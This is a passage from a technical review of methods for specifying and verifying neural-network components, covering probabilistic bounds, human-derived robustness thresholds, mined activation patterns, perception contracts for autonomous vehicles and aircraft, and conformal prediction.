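The tests used nine ACAS Xu networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The property was that the network must not recommend the advisory "clear of conflict". For one network, the tool showed in 47 seconds that the property holds with a probability between 0.985 and 1. Across all nine, the gap between the lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076. An existing tool, ProbStar, produced gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and took longer on every network.

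A simple baseline that always halves a box's longest side did not finish within two hours on any of these networks. Li and colleagues attribute this baseline to Boetius and colleagues, but the result does not contradict PV's 92% success rate in the comparison above. In that comparison, PV could stop once its bounds showed whether the probability was at least 95%. The baseline had to continue until every undecided box had at most a very small probability, and it lacked PV's better ways of choosing splits.

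A rocket landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons was harder. Li and colleagues obtained gaps between 0.079 and 0.65 in 13 to 34 seconds, while ProbStar's gaps ranged from 0.36 to 0.83. A gap of 0.65 leaves the probability almost unknown. With 18,445 random runs, one could estimate it to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and the runs would take very little time on such a small network. Guaranteed bounds are worth the effort when even a small chance of a wrong verdict is unacceptable and the network is small enough for the bounds to be narrow.

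### RNN-ProVe: sampling from a network's memory

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so its output also depends on earlier inputs. To find out how often such a network makes a bad decision in a given situation, a developer needs to know which hidden states can occur in that situation. Drawing them at random from all possible lists of numbers would include many that no sequence of events produces.

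Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement*, address this with RNN-ProVe, which combines a statistical bound with a second learned component. During the network's training, RNN-ProVe records situations and the hidden states that occur in them. It uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state is feasible in a situation. It then draws hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how often the network makes a bad decision in the rest.

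The permitted error has three parts: the classifier's observed error rate, the uncertainty about that error rate, and the sampling error in the final count. In the paper's example, the total is 5%, made up of 1%, 2% and 2%, and the required confidence is 99.9%. Each of the two statistical estimates may be wrong with a probability of 0.0005. Hoeffding's inequality then requires:

n ≥ ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.02²) = ln(4,000) / 0.0008 ≈ 10,368

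RNN-ProVe needs 10,368 examples to check the classifier and the same number of feasible hidden states for the final count. This figure follows from the paper's theorem, although the paper uses ln(2,000) and reports 10,362. In one test, the classifier accepted about one candidate in eight, so the final count alone would take about 82,000 candidates.

Marzari and Marchesini tested networks that steer an agent around obstacles on a grid. On a 4×4 grid, an exact method took 223 seconds to find bad decisions in 1.44% of feasible hidden states. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42% in less than 0.1 seconds. Without the classifier, sampling gave an estimate of 23.87%, because most of the hidden states it counted could not occur. On a 16×16 grid, the exact method did not finish within 45 minutes. RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79% with an error margin of 2.61 percentage points, which is small enough to show that bad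 decisions are uncommon but too large to give a precise rate.

The guarantee depends on the classifier. Its error rate on held-out examples is informative about the final count only if those examples resemble the randomly drawn hidden states, and Hoeffding's inequality cannot establish that they do. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well the training data cover the feasible histories.

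### What invalidates a statistical guarantee

The sampling formulas assume that the trials are independent. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* points out that they are if the inputs are drawn independently and the network carries no information from one trial to the next. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption. Five minutes of driving at ten images per second produce 3,000 images. If these were independent and the detector made no errors, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. But if the video consists of 30 scenes of 100 frames each, and the detector always gets a whole scene either right or wrong, there are only 30 independent trials, and the same error-free result shows only that the failure rate is at most 9.5%.

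The number of pairs can also overstate the number of independent samples. A developer can form 499,500 pairs from 1,000 photographs, but each photograph appears in 999 of them, so one unusual photograph can affect many trials. Using each photograph only once gives 500 independent pairs.

Reusing a test set also invalidates the calculation. If a developer trains 20 versions of a detector that all fail on slightly more than one image in 1,000, each has a nearly 5% chance of passing the 2,995-image test. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A developer who plans to test 20 versions can limit each one's chance of passing undeservedly to 0.25%, which requires 5,989 images. If the developer looks at the errors and retrains the detector to correct them, the developer needs new images because the old ones are no longer a fair test.

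The formulas also assume that we can tell correctly whether each trial failed. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the detector's true failure rate can exceed the measured one by up to two percentage points. A test that limits disagreement with the labels to 0.1% then limits actual errors only to 2.1%, however many images it uses. The risk is greatest when the detector learned from labels with the same mistakes, because it then agrees with the wrong labels in the test. Relational specifications avoid this problem because they need no labels.

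Finally, a guarantee for D may not hold for another distribution, whether it comes from a calculated bound or from sampling. The effect is limited if the new distribution only changes how often known conditions occur. Suppose a detector fails on at most 0.1% of images when one image in ten is taken at night. It can then fail on at most 1% of night images. If nine in ten images are taken at night instead, and the night images are of the same kind, the overall failure rate is at most 0.9%. There is no such limit for conditions that never occur under D.

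## Can human judgement or the network itself supply the specification?

A rule that snow must not change a detector's answer needs a limit on the amount of snow. Developers can set that limit by measuring when people stop recognising what is in the picture. Some researchers instead derive specifications from the trained network by finding which internal conditions accompany each of its answers. Both methods produce statements that a program can check, but somebody still has to establish that they are right.

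### If a person can see it

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the component's either. An experiment sets the limit of this invariance.

The settings of an image editor are a poor scale for such a limit. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, but the same setting can wash out a photograph that is already bright. Hu and colleagues therefore define the visual change Δv between an original image x and an altered image x′:

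Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible to people or improves the image

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original image survives a change. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 when nothing survives. A second formula identifies changes too small to see. In one example, a photograph of a car has a Δv of 0.507 after a change in brightness and 0.985 after heavy defocus blur.

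Correctness-preservation requires the component to be right at least as often on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c as on the originals. The threshold t_c is the largest visual change that people tolerate without becoming less accurate. Prediction-preservation needs no labels, because it compares the component's answers with each other:

Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that Δv ≤ t_p] ≥ Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that Δv ≤ ε]

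Here t_p is the largest change at which people still answer consistently, and ε is so small that only the least altered 5% of pairs fall below it. The right-hand side is not 1 because even a barely visible change alters some answers.

A component can satisfy either requirement and still perform its task poorly. In an example from the paper, ResNet50 correctly classifies one of three original photographs and two of six altered ones. It satisfies correctness-preservation because its accuracy is one third on both sets. Like other relational specifications, each requirement must therefore be combined with a minimum accuracy.

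### An experiment with 2,000 people

To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues showed photographs to about 2,000 people recruited online. Each photograph appeared for 0.2 seconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant had to decide whether it contained a car. They kept the exposure short to make the comparison with a network fair. The team used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to choose eight transformations that could endanger people. For each one they prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

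The team then sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where people did statistically significantly worse than on the originals. They repeated the experiment with four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller and look blurred.

| Transformation | ImageNet, t_c | ImageNet, t_p | CIFAR-10, t_c | CIFAR-10, t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
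| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Shifted colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |

For frost on ImageNet, a classifier's accuracy must therefore not fall up to a Δv of 0.84. Up to a Δv of 0.91, its answers must remain as consistent as they are under barely visible changes. The brightness thresholds for ImageNet are less certain, because another passage of the paper gives them as 0.80 and 0.86.

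None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. The ImageNet classifiers came close, losing between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of accuracy within the range that people tolerate. The CIFAR-10 classifiers lost between 0.8 and 8 points. The failures did not surprise the team, since nobody had trained these networks on images that covered the whole range.

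The test is also stricter for classifiers than for people. The human threshold lies where a decline becomes statistically significant, so smaller declines don't count against people. A classifier has to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy does not decline at all, and one whose accuracy stayed exactly the same would pass at most about one such test in 20.

Two years later, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) published a larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, which tested 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image corruption, with 16 categories instead of two. They replaced the threshold with an average over the full range of Δv from 0 to 1. Their main index is the share of human performance that a model reproduces. If people are right 80% of the time on average, and a model's shortfall averages 8 percentage points over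 the range, the index is 1 − 0.08/0.80 = 0.9. The index gives a model no credit for doing better than people at some levels of corruption.

No model matched people across the whole range of corruption levels, though a few did slightly better than people at particular levels. People coped about equally well with different types of noise, but the networks did not, so testing a network on one type may reveal little about how it handles another. Further training on the altered images brought networks closer to human performance. The models in both studies are now old, so these results should not be used to judge current ones.

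### Limits of human thresholds

A threshold based on statistical significance depends on the size of the experiment. With fewer participants, a real decline is harder to detect, so the threshold rises and the requirement on the component becomes stricter. Some of the values also look unstable. For changes in image contrast, t_p is 0.28 on ImageNet and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 images are harder to recognise to begin with.

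To check whether their thresholds would carry over to new photographs, Hu and colleagues recalculated the performance curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. The curves agreed with the curve for all images, but this is weak evidence because each subset was drawn from those same images. They claim only that developers can reuse the thresholds for the same task and kind of image. A company testing a pedestrian detector on dashboard footage would have to repeat the experiment.

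The thresholds are averages over people and photographs, and Δv describes the whole image. A patch of frost that covers only a distant pedestrian barely changes the image as a whole, so Δv stays low even though nobody can see the pedestrian. At the same Δv, a thin layer of frost over the entire image may leave every pedestrian visible. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that Δv also does not work for geometric changes such as rotation.

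Human performance may be too low a standard for a safety requirement. A driver usually has more than 0.2 seconds to look, and drivers overlook pedestrians in dark clothes at night, whereas a car with radar could do better. For some functions the standard is irrelevant. An emergency brake, for example, also needs the distance to a person, and the experiment did not measure how well people judge distance.

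Hu and colleagues address the opposite objection, that human performance may be too hard for a network to match. They keep the standard because they consider it a fair comparison, and they suggest that training on suitably altered images might let networks meet it. They also concede that choosing transformation settings at random may not suit every use, since a car in the tropics rarely drives through heavy snow.

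### Mining activation patterns

Geng and colleagues look for the specification inside the trained network. A neuron with a ReLU is active if its output is positive and inactive if it is zero. Images with the same label often activate many of the same neurons, even when their pixels differ greatly. The team calls such a combination of active and inactive neurons a neural activation pattern.

The pattern for the digit 1 comes from running the network on every training image labelled 1 and recording which neurons are active. A neuron is marked "on" if it is active for at least a share q of these images, and "off" if it is inactive for at least that share. Every other neuron is marked "any", meaning that its state doesn't matter. In a small example with six neurons, eight of ten training points produce the states on, off, off, on, off, on. The other two points differ only in the second neuron.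 With q = 1, the pattern is on, any, off, on, off, on.

The pattern P for a label then serves as a precondition:

for all inputs x, x follows P implies f(x) = the label

A verifier can check this formula for every possible input, including images unlike any in the training set. The pattern also makes the proof easier, because it fixes the signs of many neurons for which the verifier would otherwise have to consider separate cases.

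The choice of q determines how many images the specification covers. Lowering q adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images satisfy all its conditions. The table uses the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| q | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images that follow the pattern for their own digit (of 10,000) | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
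| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

With q = 0.99, the tool Marabou proved that the network labels every input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1s, whereas small neighbourhoods around the training images covered none. The average over all ten digits is 78%. With q = 1, the pattern was too general, and Marabou found inputs that follow it but get another label.

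Geng and colleagues also added patterns to the ordinary local robustness requirement. They took seven MNIST images for which tools had already found a counterexample within a distance of 0.05. When the altered images also had to follow the pattern, Marabou proved six of the seven robust up to a distance of 0.3. The new requirement excludes the earlier counterexamples because they do not follow the pattern, but they still exist and an attacker can still use them.

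A pattern with fewer neurons covers more inputs, but it is useful only if the property can still be proved. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove neurons one at a time and use Marabou to check after each removal whether the proof still succeeds. In the region of ACAS Xu inputs where the correct advisory is a weak left turn, neighbourhoods around three reference points covered 4% of the region, a pattern mined from the whole region covered 26%, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32%. For the large image classifier VGG-19, they could estimate which neurons matter, but current tools could not verify the result.

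### A network's mistakes in its own specification

A mined pattern describes what the network responds to, which may not be what people mean by the label. Suppose again that most pedestrians in the training photographs walked in front of brick walls, and the network learned to respond to bricks. The pattern for "pedestrian" would consist largely of neurons that respond to bricks. It would cover most test photographs from the same source, and a verifier could correctly prove that every image following it gets the answer "yes", even though the network had learned the wrong thing.

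Something similar happened on a small scale with the digits. In 24 cases at q = 0.99, a test image followed the pattern for a digit other than its label. Where the proof holds for such a pattern, the network is guaranteed to label the image differently from the data set.

Geng and colleagues reply that the labels are wrong. They show misclassified images that follow the wrong pattern, such as a 7 that the network classifies as a 2, and argue that a person would agree with the network. They may well be right about these examples, but they chose the images after the network had misclassified them. People who knew neither the original label nor the network's output would be better judges.

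In the 2024 paper, the team describes a chicken-and-egg problem, since verification needs the definition that developers could not write in the first place. The team proposes learning the specification too, and suggests that a pattern covering all the data of a class could count as a machine-checkable definition of it. However, the pattern would define the class only as this particular network represents it. A second network trained on the same data would have different neurons and a different definition, and if the two networks disagreed about a photograph, neither pattern could be used to decide which network was right.

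### A learned precondition for Audi's network

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* studies a network that Audi developed as a backup for the main system. The network takes images of the road and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. The goal was to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but the engineers could state this requirement only in words, not in terms of pixels.

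They trained a small second network to recognise right-hand bends, using images that people had labelled. Its inputs are the values of neurons near the output of Audi's network, rather than the image itself. The verifier can therefore ignore the earlier layers and search for neuron values for which the second network detects a right-hand bend and Audi's network steers far left. If there are none, the property holds for every image that the second network classifies as a right-hand bend.

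The engineers recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron on training images from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, and restricted the search to these ranges to exclude values that no camera image could cause. They also used the differences between neighbouring neurons, because separate ranges were often too loose. The proof holds only while the values stay within the recorded limits, so the car needs a monitor that warns when they do not.

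The engineers proved that, under these conditions, the network never steers far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there, and suspect a weakness in Audi's network. For another precondition, traffic in the next lane, the second network did hardly better than chance. The engineers attribute this to information loss: by the last layers, only the information used to compute the output remains.

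The basic proof assumes that the second network recognises right-hand bends perfectly on every possible image. The engineers also consider the case where it misses some. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that the second network misses. If 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the second network misses one in 50 of them, γ is only 0.1%, but the proof does not cover 2% of the bends.

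The second network may also miss the bends where Audi's network steers dangerously, because both depend on the same early layers. If these layers encode a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, Audi's network may steer left and the second network will detect no right-hand bend. The proof would still hold, because it only covers images in which the second network detects a right-hand bend. The engineers need labelled images of right-hand bends to find out how often this happens.

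### Specifications in human concepts

Vision-language models offer a way to write preconditions in ordinary words. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, present a language for rules such as:

f(x) = "truck" implies wheels(x) > ears(x)

This means that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than "ears". The strengths come from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and an image and a text that match get similar lists. To represent "metallic", for example, the team averages the lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They then fit a linear map from the classifier's internal numbers to CLIP's, so that the verifier can work with the classifier's last layer instead of analysing CLIP's image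 network. Each check takes at most a few seconds.

They tried this on a classifier with ten labels, including trucks, cars and cats. To test whether CLIP's concepts match human ones, they used existing human annotations to derive 522 comparisons that should hold. For example, an image of a truck should match "wheels" more closely than "wings". Most of the truck comparisons held on most test images, but those involving "text" often failed.

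The team states that the proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the concepts. They defend relying on CLIP by saying that they test its interpretation statistically, use only concepts it represents well, and expect larger models to do better. The rules held only in small regions of the classifier's internal numbers, and any region where all the rules for a label held at once was a single point. The team attributes many of the violations to combinations of numbers that no real image produces.

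*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to check the concepts. It examines which visual concepts vision-language models use to answer questions. Its case studies include models misled by a visual concept and models that failed to use a cue their image network had picked up.

CLIP is also more likely to be wrong about images that the classifier gets wrong. In a follow-up with the same two models, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used CLIP to judge where the classifier had gone wrong. The classifier mislabelled 163 of 5,000 test images, and CLIP was wrong about 18 of these. CLIP's overall error rate was only 1.2%, so it should have been wrong about only two if the models' errors were unrelated. Some of the 18 images may be hard or wrongly labelled, but a rule checked through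 CLIP is still least reliable on the images the classifier gets wrong, where the check is most needed.

The same team tried to detect misclassifications during operation by comparing each image's concepts with those typical of right and wrong answers. They report a detection accuracy of about 80% in the introduction, but their overall result for misclassifications is 16.3%. The results for individual labels range from 50% to 100%, and an overall rate cannot be below the lowest of them, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measured differently. The team acknowledges that people may also choose the wrong concepts for a label, and that one model and one data set do not support general claims.

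### Evidence from outside the network

To avoid this circularity, a developer needs evidence whose errors have different causes from the network's. The simplest kind is a new set of images, labelled by people who have not seen the network's answers. The developer selects the images that follow the mined pattern for a digit and counts how many are labelled as something other than that digit. None of the 959 MNIST images that followed the pattern for 1 at q = 0.99 had a different label. If these were a fresh random sample, the developer could be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such images have a different label. But the team had already used the same test images to compare values of q, so a valid bound would require new images.

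The proof guarantees that the network answers "1" whenever the pattern is present. The labels give only an estimate of how often an image with the pattern really is a 1, so they do not rule out a 7 that contains the pattern.

Other measurements can replace human labels for some tasks. A surveyed road map and a satellite position show whether the road bends to the right, without using the camera. An engineer could compare this information with the second network's outputs over thousands of kilometres and see which bends it misses. In a simulator, the scene description can replace human labels for artificial images.

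It also helps to look for images that show the intended concept without its likely substitutes, or the substitutes without the concept. Photographs of brick walls without people, and of people in open fields, would quickly reveal a network that responds to bricks instead of pedestrians. Random photographs from the original source would not, because pedestrians and bricks occur together there.

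## Can a requirement on the whole system replace a specification of the component?

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the vehicle instead of the detector. For example, a moving autonomous car must keep a minimum distance from any object. This is a system-level requirement, which applies to the whole machine and does not mention the learned component. It refers to positions and speeds, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

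Engineers still need a requirement on the detector to test it separately and to prove the car safe without modelling every possible camera image. But they can derive that requirement from the requirement on the car.

### The braking requirement as a formula

Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distance and speed. It adds time operators to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment", and F[0,5] means "at some moment within the next five seconds". If the minimum distance is 2 metres, the requirement reads:

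G (speed > 0 implies distance ≥ 2)

Read aloud, this is: "At every moment, if the car is moving, the nearest object is at least 2 metres away."

The language can also give each run a number instead of "true" or "false". For the simpler formula G (distance ≥ 2), this number is the smallest value of distance − 2 during the run. If the car's smallest distance during a run is 2.3 metres, the run scores 0.3; if it is 1.5 metres, the run scores −0.5. Seshia and colleagues recommend such quantitative languages because machine-learning developers usually express their goals as costs or rewards. A test program can use the number to search for the most dangerous scenes.

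Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give another example. A car must make an emergency stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian in the road:

G (pedestrian implies F[0,5] speed = 0)

The formula's meaning depends on what "pedestrian" stands for. If it stands for a detection, a car whose detector misses everyone satisfies the formula. If it stands for a person who is actually present, the formula is a requirement on the whole car, and a tester needs to know where the people are, for instance from a simulator's scene description.

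A parked car satisfies both formulas, so the car also needs a requirement to make progress. To limit braking without cause, an engineer could add:

G (full braking implies time to collision < 4)

This allows full braking only when the car is less than four seconds from hitting something. However, an emergency brake such as SMIRK also has to avoid braking for traffic cones. A formula that forbids braking for cones has to distinguish them from pedestrians, so it needs the term "pedestrian", which the system-level requirement was meant to avoid.

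### Why accuracy per image is not enough

A test drive that ends in a collision does not show whether the detector, the controller or the brakes were at fault. If the vehicle requirement is the only one, developers have to repeat all the driving tests for every new version of the detector. Proving that the vehicle meets the requirement is harder than testing it, because the verifier needs a model of how each scene, in each kind of light and weather, turns into an image.

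The usual solution is assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers prove that the vehicle is safe if the detector meets some requirement, then check separately whether the detector meets it. This works only if the requirement is strong enough to guarantee the vehicle's safety, and a requirement on per-image accuracy is too weak.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and the car hits the pedestrian if the detector misses ten images in a row, or one second of video at ten images per second. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If all ten images fail together, for instance because the pedestrian's coat matches the background, the probability is one in 10. In an intermediate case, where each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, it is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%. The accuracy per image is the same in all three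 cases.

Accuracy also does not reflect where the errors occur. A miss at 70 metres does no harm if the detector finds the pedestrian at 60 metres, but a miss at 15 metres may be fatal.

### From the vehicle to the network in SMIRK

SMIRK's developers derived numerical targets for the network from the hazards to the vehicle. These targets apply only to objects less than four seconds from collision. A car at 72 km/h covers 80 metres in that time, which is consistent with the 80-metre limit in the accuracy target.

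The target for sequences of five images is that 99% of them contain at most one image with a miss. This is much stricter than the 7% limit on missed pedestrians. If a network misses 7% of images independently, only 95.8% of sequences meet this condition. To reach 99%, the network can miss only about 3.3% of images if misses are independent, and only 1% if it always misses either all five images in a sequence or none.

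The sequence target therefore addresses correlated errors, but it does not prove that the vehicle is safe. A network could meet the target and still miss the same pedestrian in every image of one sequence in a hundred.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies a set of allowed perception outputs for each true state of the system. Engineers choose these sets so that the whole system stays safe as long as each perception output is in the set for the current state.

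Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and needs 25 metres to stop. Its perception component reports the distance to a pedestrian ten times per second, and the controller brakes at full power whenever the reported distance is at most 40 metres. The car must stop at least 2 metres before the pedestrian, so it has to start braking by 27 metres. It travels 2 metres between images, so the controller has to react to every image taken at 29 metres or less. To avoid unnecessary braking, the engineers also want no braking beyond 60 metres. The contract is then:

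| True distance | Allowed reports |
|---|---|
| Up to 29 metres | At most 40 metres |
| Between 29 and 60 metres | Anything |
| More than 60 metres | More than 40 metres, or no pedestrian |

The contract allows the component to report a pedestrian 35 metres away as being 45 metres away, which is a large error, but it does not allow the component to miss a pedestrian 20 metres away even once.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define the idea in general terms. Let x be the true state, e the environment, such as the light and the weather, and o(x, e) the output of perception. A contract M gives a set M(x) of allowed outputs for each state, and has to meet two conditions:

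- Conformance: for every state x and environment e that the contract covers, o(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: the system meets its requirement if perception is replaced by a component that may return any output in M(x).

If both conditions hold and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the real system meets its requirement. This is because the system starts in a state that the correctness proof covers. Perception returns an output in M(x), so the next state is also one that the proof covers, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

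The contract lets testers and engineers work separately. Testers can check conformance with recorded images and measured distances, without driving the car, and engineers can prove correctness without any images. If the developers replace the detector, they need to repeat only the conformance check. The contract relates the output to the true state rather than to pixel values, so it needs no description of what a pedestrian looks like.

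### Landing an aircraft and flying a drone

Li and colleagues tested perception contracts on two simulated aircraft with real perception software. The first lands using a camera. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position and orientation. The second is a drone that flies through a series of gates. The team considered both perception systems far too complex for neural network verification tools, so they learned the contracts from samples.

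For each true state, the contract allows all outputs within some radius of a central value. Ordinary regression sets the central value, and a second regression sets the radius so that a given share of the samples falls inside. A program then calculates every state the aircraft could reach if perception returned any allowed output. If they all satisfy the requirement, the search ends. If only some do, the program divides the starting positions into smaller sets, removes lighting or weather conditions in which perception performs badly, and learns a new contract. If at some point none of the reachable states satisfies the requirement, the program reports a counterexample.

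| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that describe the state | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Target share of outputs within the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Measured share | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe simulations in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe simulations in other conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The landing study also found a danger that was not obvious in nearly ideal ambient light, where the sun at certain angles caused so much glare that the network could not find the points on the runway. At the same angles, the sun helped when the ambient light was weak. For a wider range of starting positions, the program found a set of positions and conditions from which all 30 simulated landings failed.

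The proof of safety assumes that every output conforms to the contract, which was not true in either study. In the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 outputs fell outside the contract, an average of about 14 per landing. The proof therefore does not explain why these landings were safe, and one of them left the calculated set of reachable states. Without the proof, 30 safe landings show with 95% confidence only that at most 9.5% of landings fail.

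The method also measures conformance on the same samples it used to fit the contract, so the bound that Li and colleagues take from Hoeffding's inequality does not strictly apply. With 40,000 samples, the effect may be small.

### Correcting perception while the car drives

A contract gives the possible outputs for a known state, but on the road only the output is available, not the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore reverses the contract. For each output, the method finds the true states that could have produced it, selects the most dangerous, and has the controller act as if the car were in that state. If perception reports a pedestrian at 45 metres and may be wrong by up to 10 metres, the controller uses 35 metres.

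The test used a simulated car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. A neural network that outputs a range of possible states learned the reversed contract from 5,000 examples. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather with the real perception software. The correction made another 33 safe, or 73% of the 45 failures, and increased the time to finish by an average of 2.8%.

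In the 12 scenarios that still failed, Miao and colleagues found that the true state was sometimes outside the predicted range. They chose extreme fog and rain for five of the six kinds of weather, so 73% is not an estimate of the share of failures the method would prevent on real roads.

The method also assumes that an action that is safe in a dangerous state is safe in every less dangerous one. This is plausible for braking behind another car if nobody is following closely, but less plausible for steering. A sharp right turn helps a car at the left edge of its lane but can take a car on the right side out of the lane.

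### Conformal prediction

Perception contracts need an error bound that always holds, which sampling cannot establish. Conformal prediction provides a bound that holds with a chosen probability, without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution.

Suppose a developer measures the perception error in 999 calibration trials and sorts the results from smallest to largest. If the next trial is drawn in the same way, its error has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error. The new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all 1,000 errors, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the 990th smallest calibration error.

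In general, with N calibration errors and an acceptable failure probability α, the bound is the error with this rank:

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

For α = 0.01, the developer needs at least 99 trials. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than N, so there is no finite bound.

The 99% is an average over all the sets of calibration errors that the developer might have collected. For any one set, the bound may hold for slightly more or fewer than 99% of new trials. With 999 calibration trials, the difference is typically about 0.3 percentage points.

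The trials must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive images from one drive are not exchangeable, because an error in one image makes an error in the next more likely. The developer can solve this by treating a whole drive as one trial and recording only its largest error. With 999 drives, the 990th smallest of these maxima bounds every error in the next drive with a probability of at least 99%. The bound holds whether the errors within a drive are independent or all occur together.

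Another solution is to calculate a separate bound for each time step and divide the acceptable failure probability among the steps. For all the bounds to hold with 95% probability over a run of 90 steps, each may fail with a probability of at most 0.056%. This takes at least 1,799 calibration runs and usually gives very wide bounds.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

One bound for a whole drive is often too pessimistic, because perception may be poor in one place and good everywhere else. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the possible states into regions and calculate a bound for each. (This is a different team from the one that mined activation patterns.)

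For each run, they record the largest error in each region. They then divide the acceptable failure probability among the regions. With three regions and a total of 5%, for example, two regions might get 2% each and the third 1%. If all 999 calibration runs pass through every region, the bound is the 980th smallest recorded error in each of the first two regions and the 990th smallest in the third. The chance that any bound fails is at most the sum of the three probabilities, so all the bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 95%.

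A reachability analysis then uses these bounds to calculate every state the system could reach. Suppose a car is between 50 and 52 metres from an obstacle and the error in that region is at most 3 metres. Perception may then report anything from 47 to 55 metres. The analysis calculates every action the controller could take in response, and from these the range of possible distances at the next step. It repeats this for each step, using the bound for whichever region the car is in. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the next run is safe with a probability of at least 95%.

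A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution, chooses the regions and the probability for each. It gives more weight to regions that the system visits often and to early steps, because uncertainty grows with each step. The team used separate runs to choose the regions and to calculate the bounds, so the choice of regions does not invalidate the guarantee.

Geng and colleagues compared their method, in two tests, with an existing one whose bounds depend on time instead of state. The first was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to gain momentum on one hill to climb another; here a neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. In the second, a one-tenth-scale racing car took a corner using laser measurements. Each test used 2,000 runs for calibration and another 2,000 to check the bounds.

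| | Bounds by state | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: hours of verification | 256 | 48 |
| Racing car: total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: test runs within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
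| Racing car: hours of verification | 213 | 196 |

The table shows the version of each method with the smallest reachable sets. For Mountain Car, state-dependent bounds reduced the total width by 21%, but verification took more than five times as long. The improvement also required several regions, because with only two the sets were much larger than those of the existing method. For the racing car, the total area was almost the same, and the car's guaranteed distance from the wall increased by about a centimetre.

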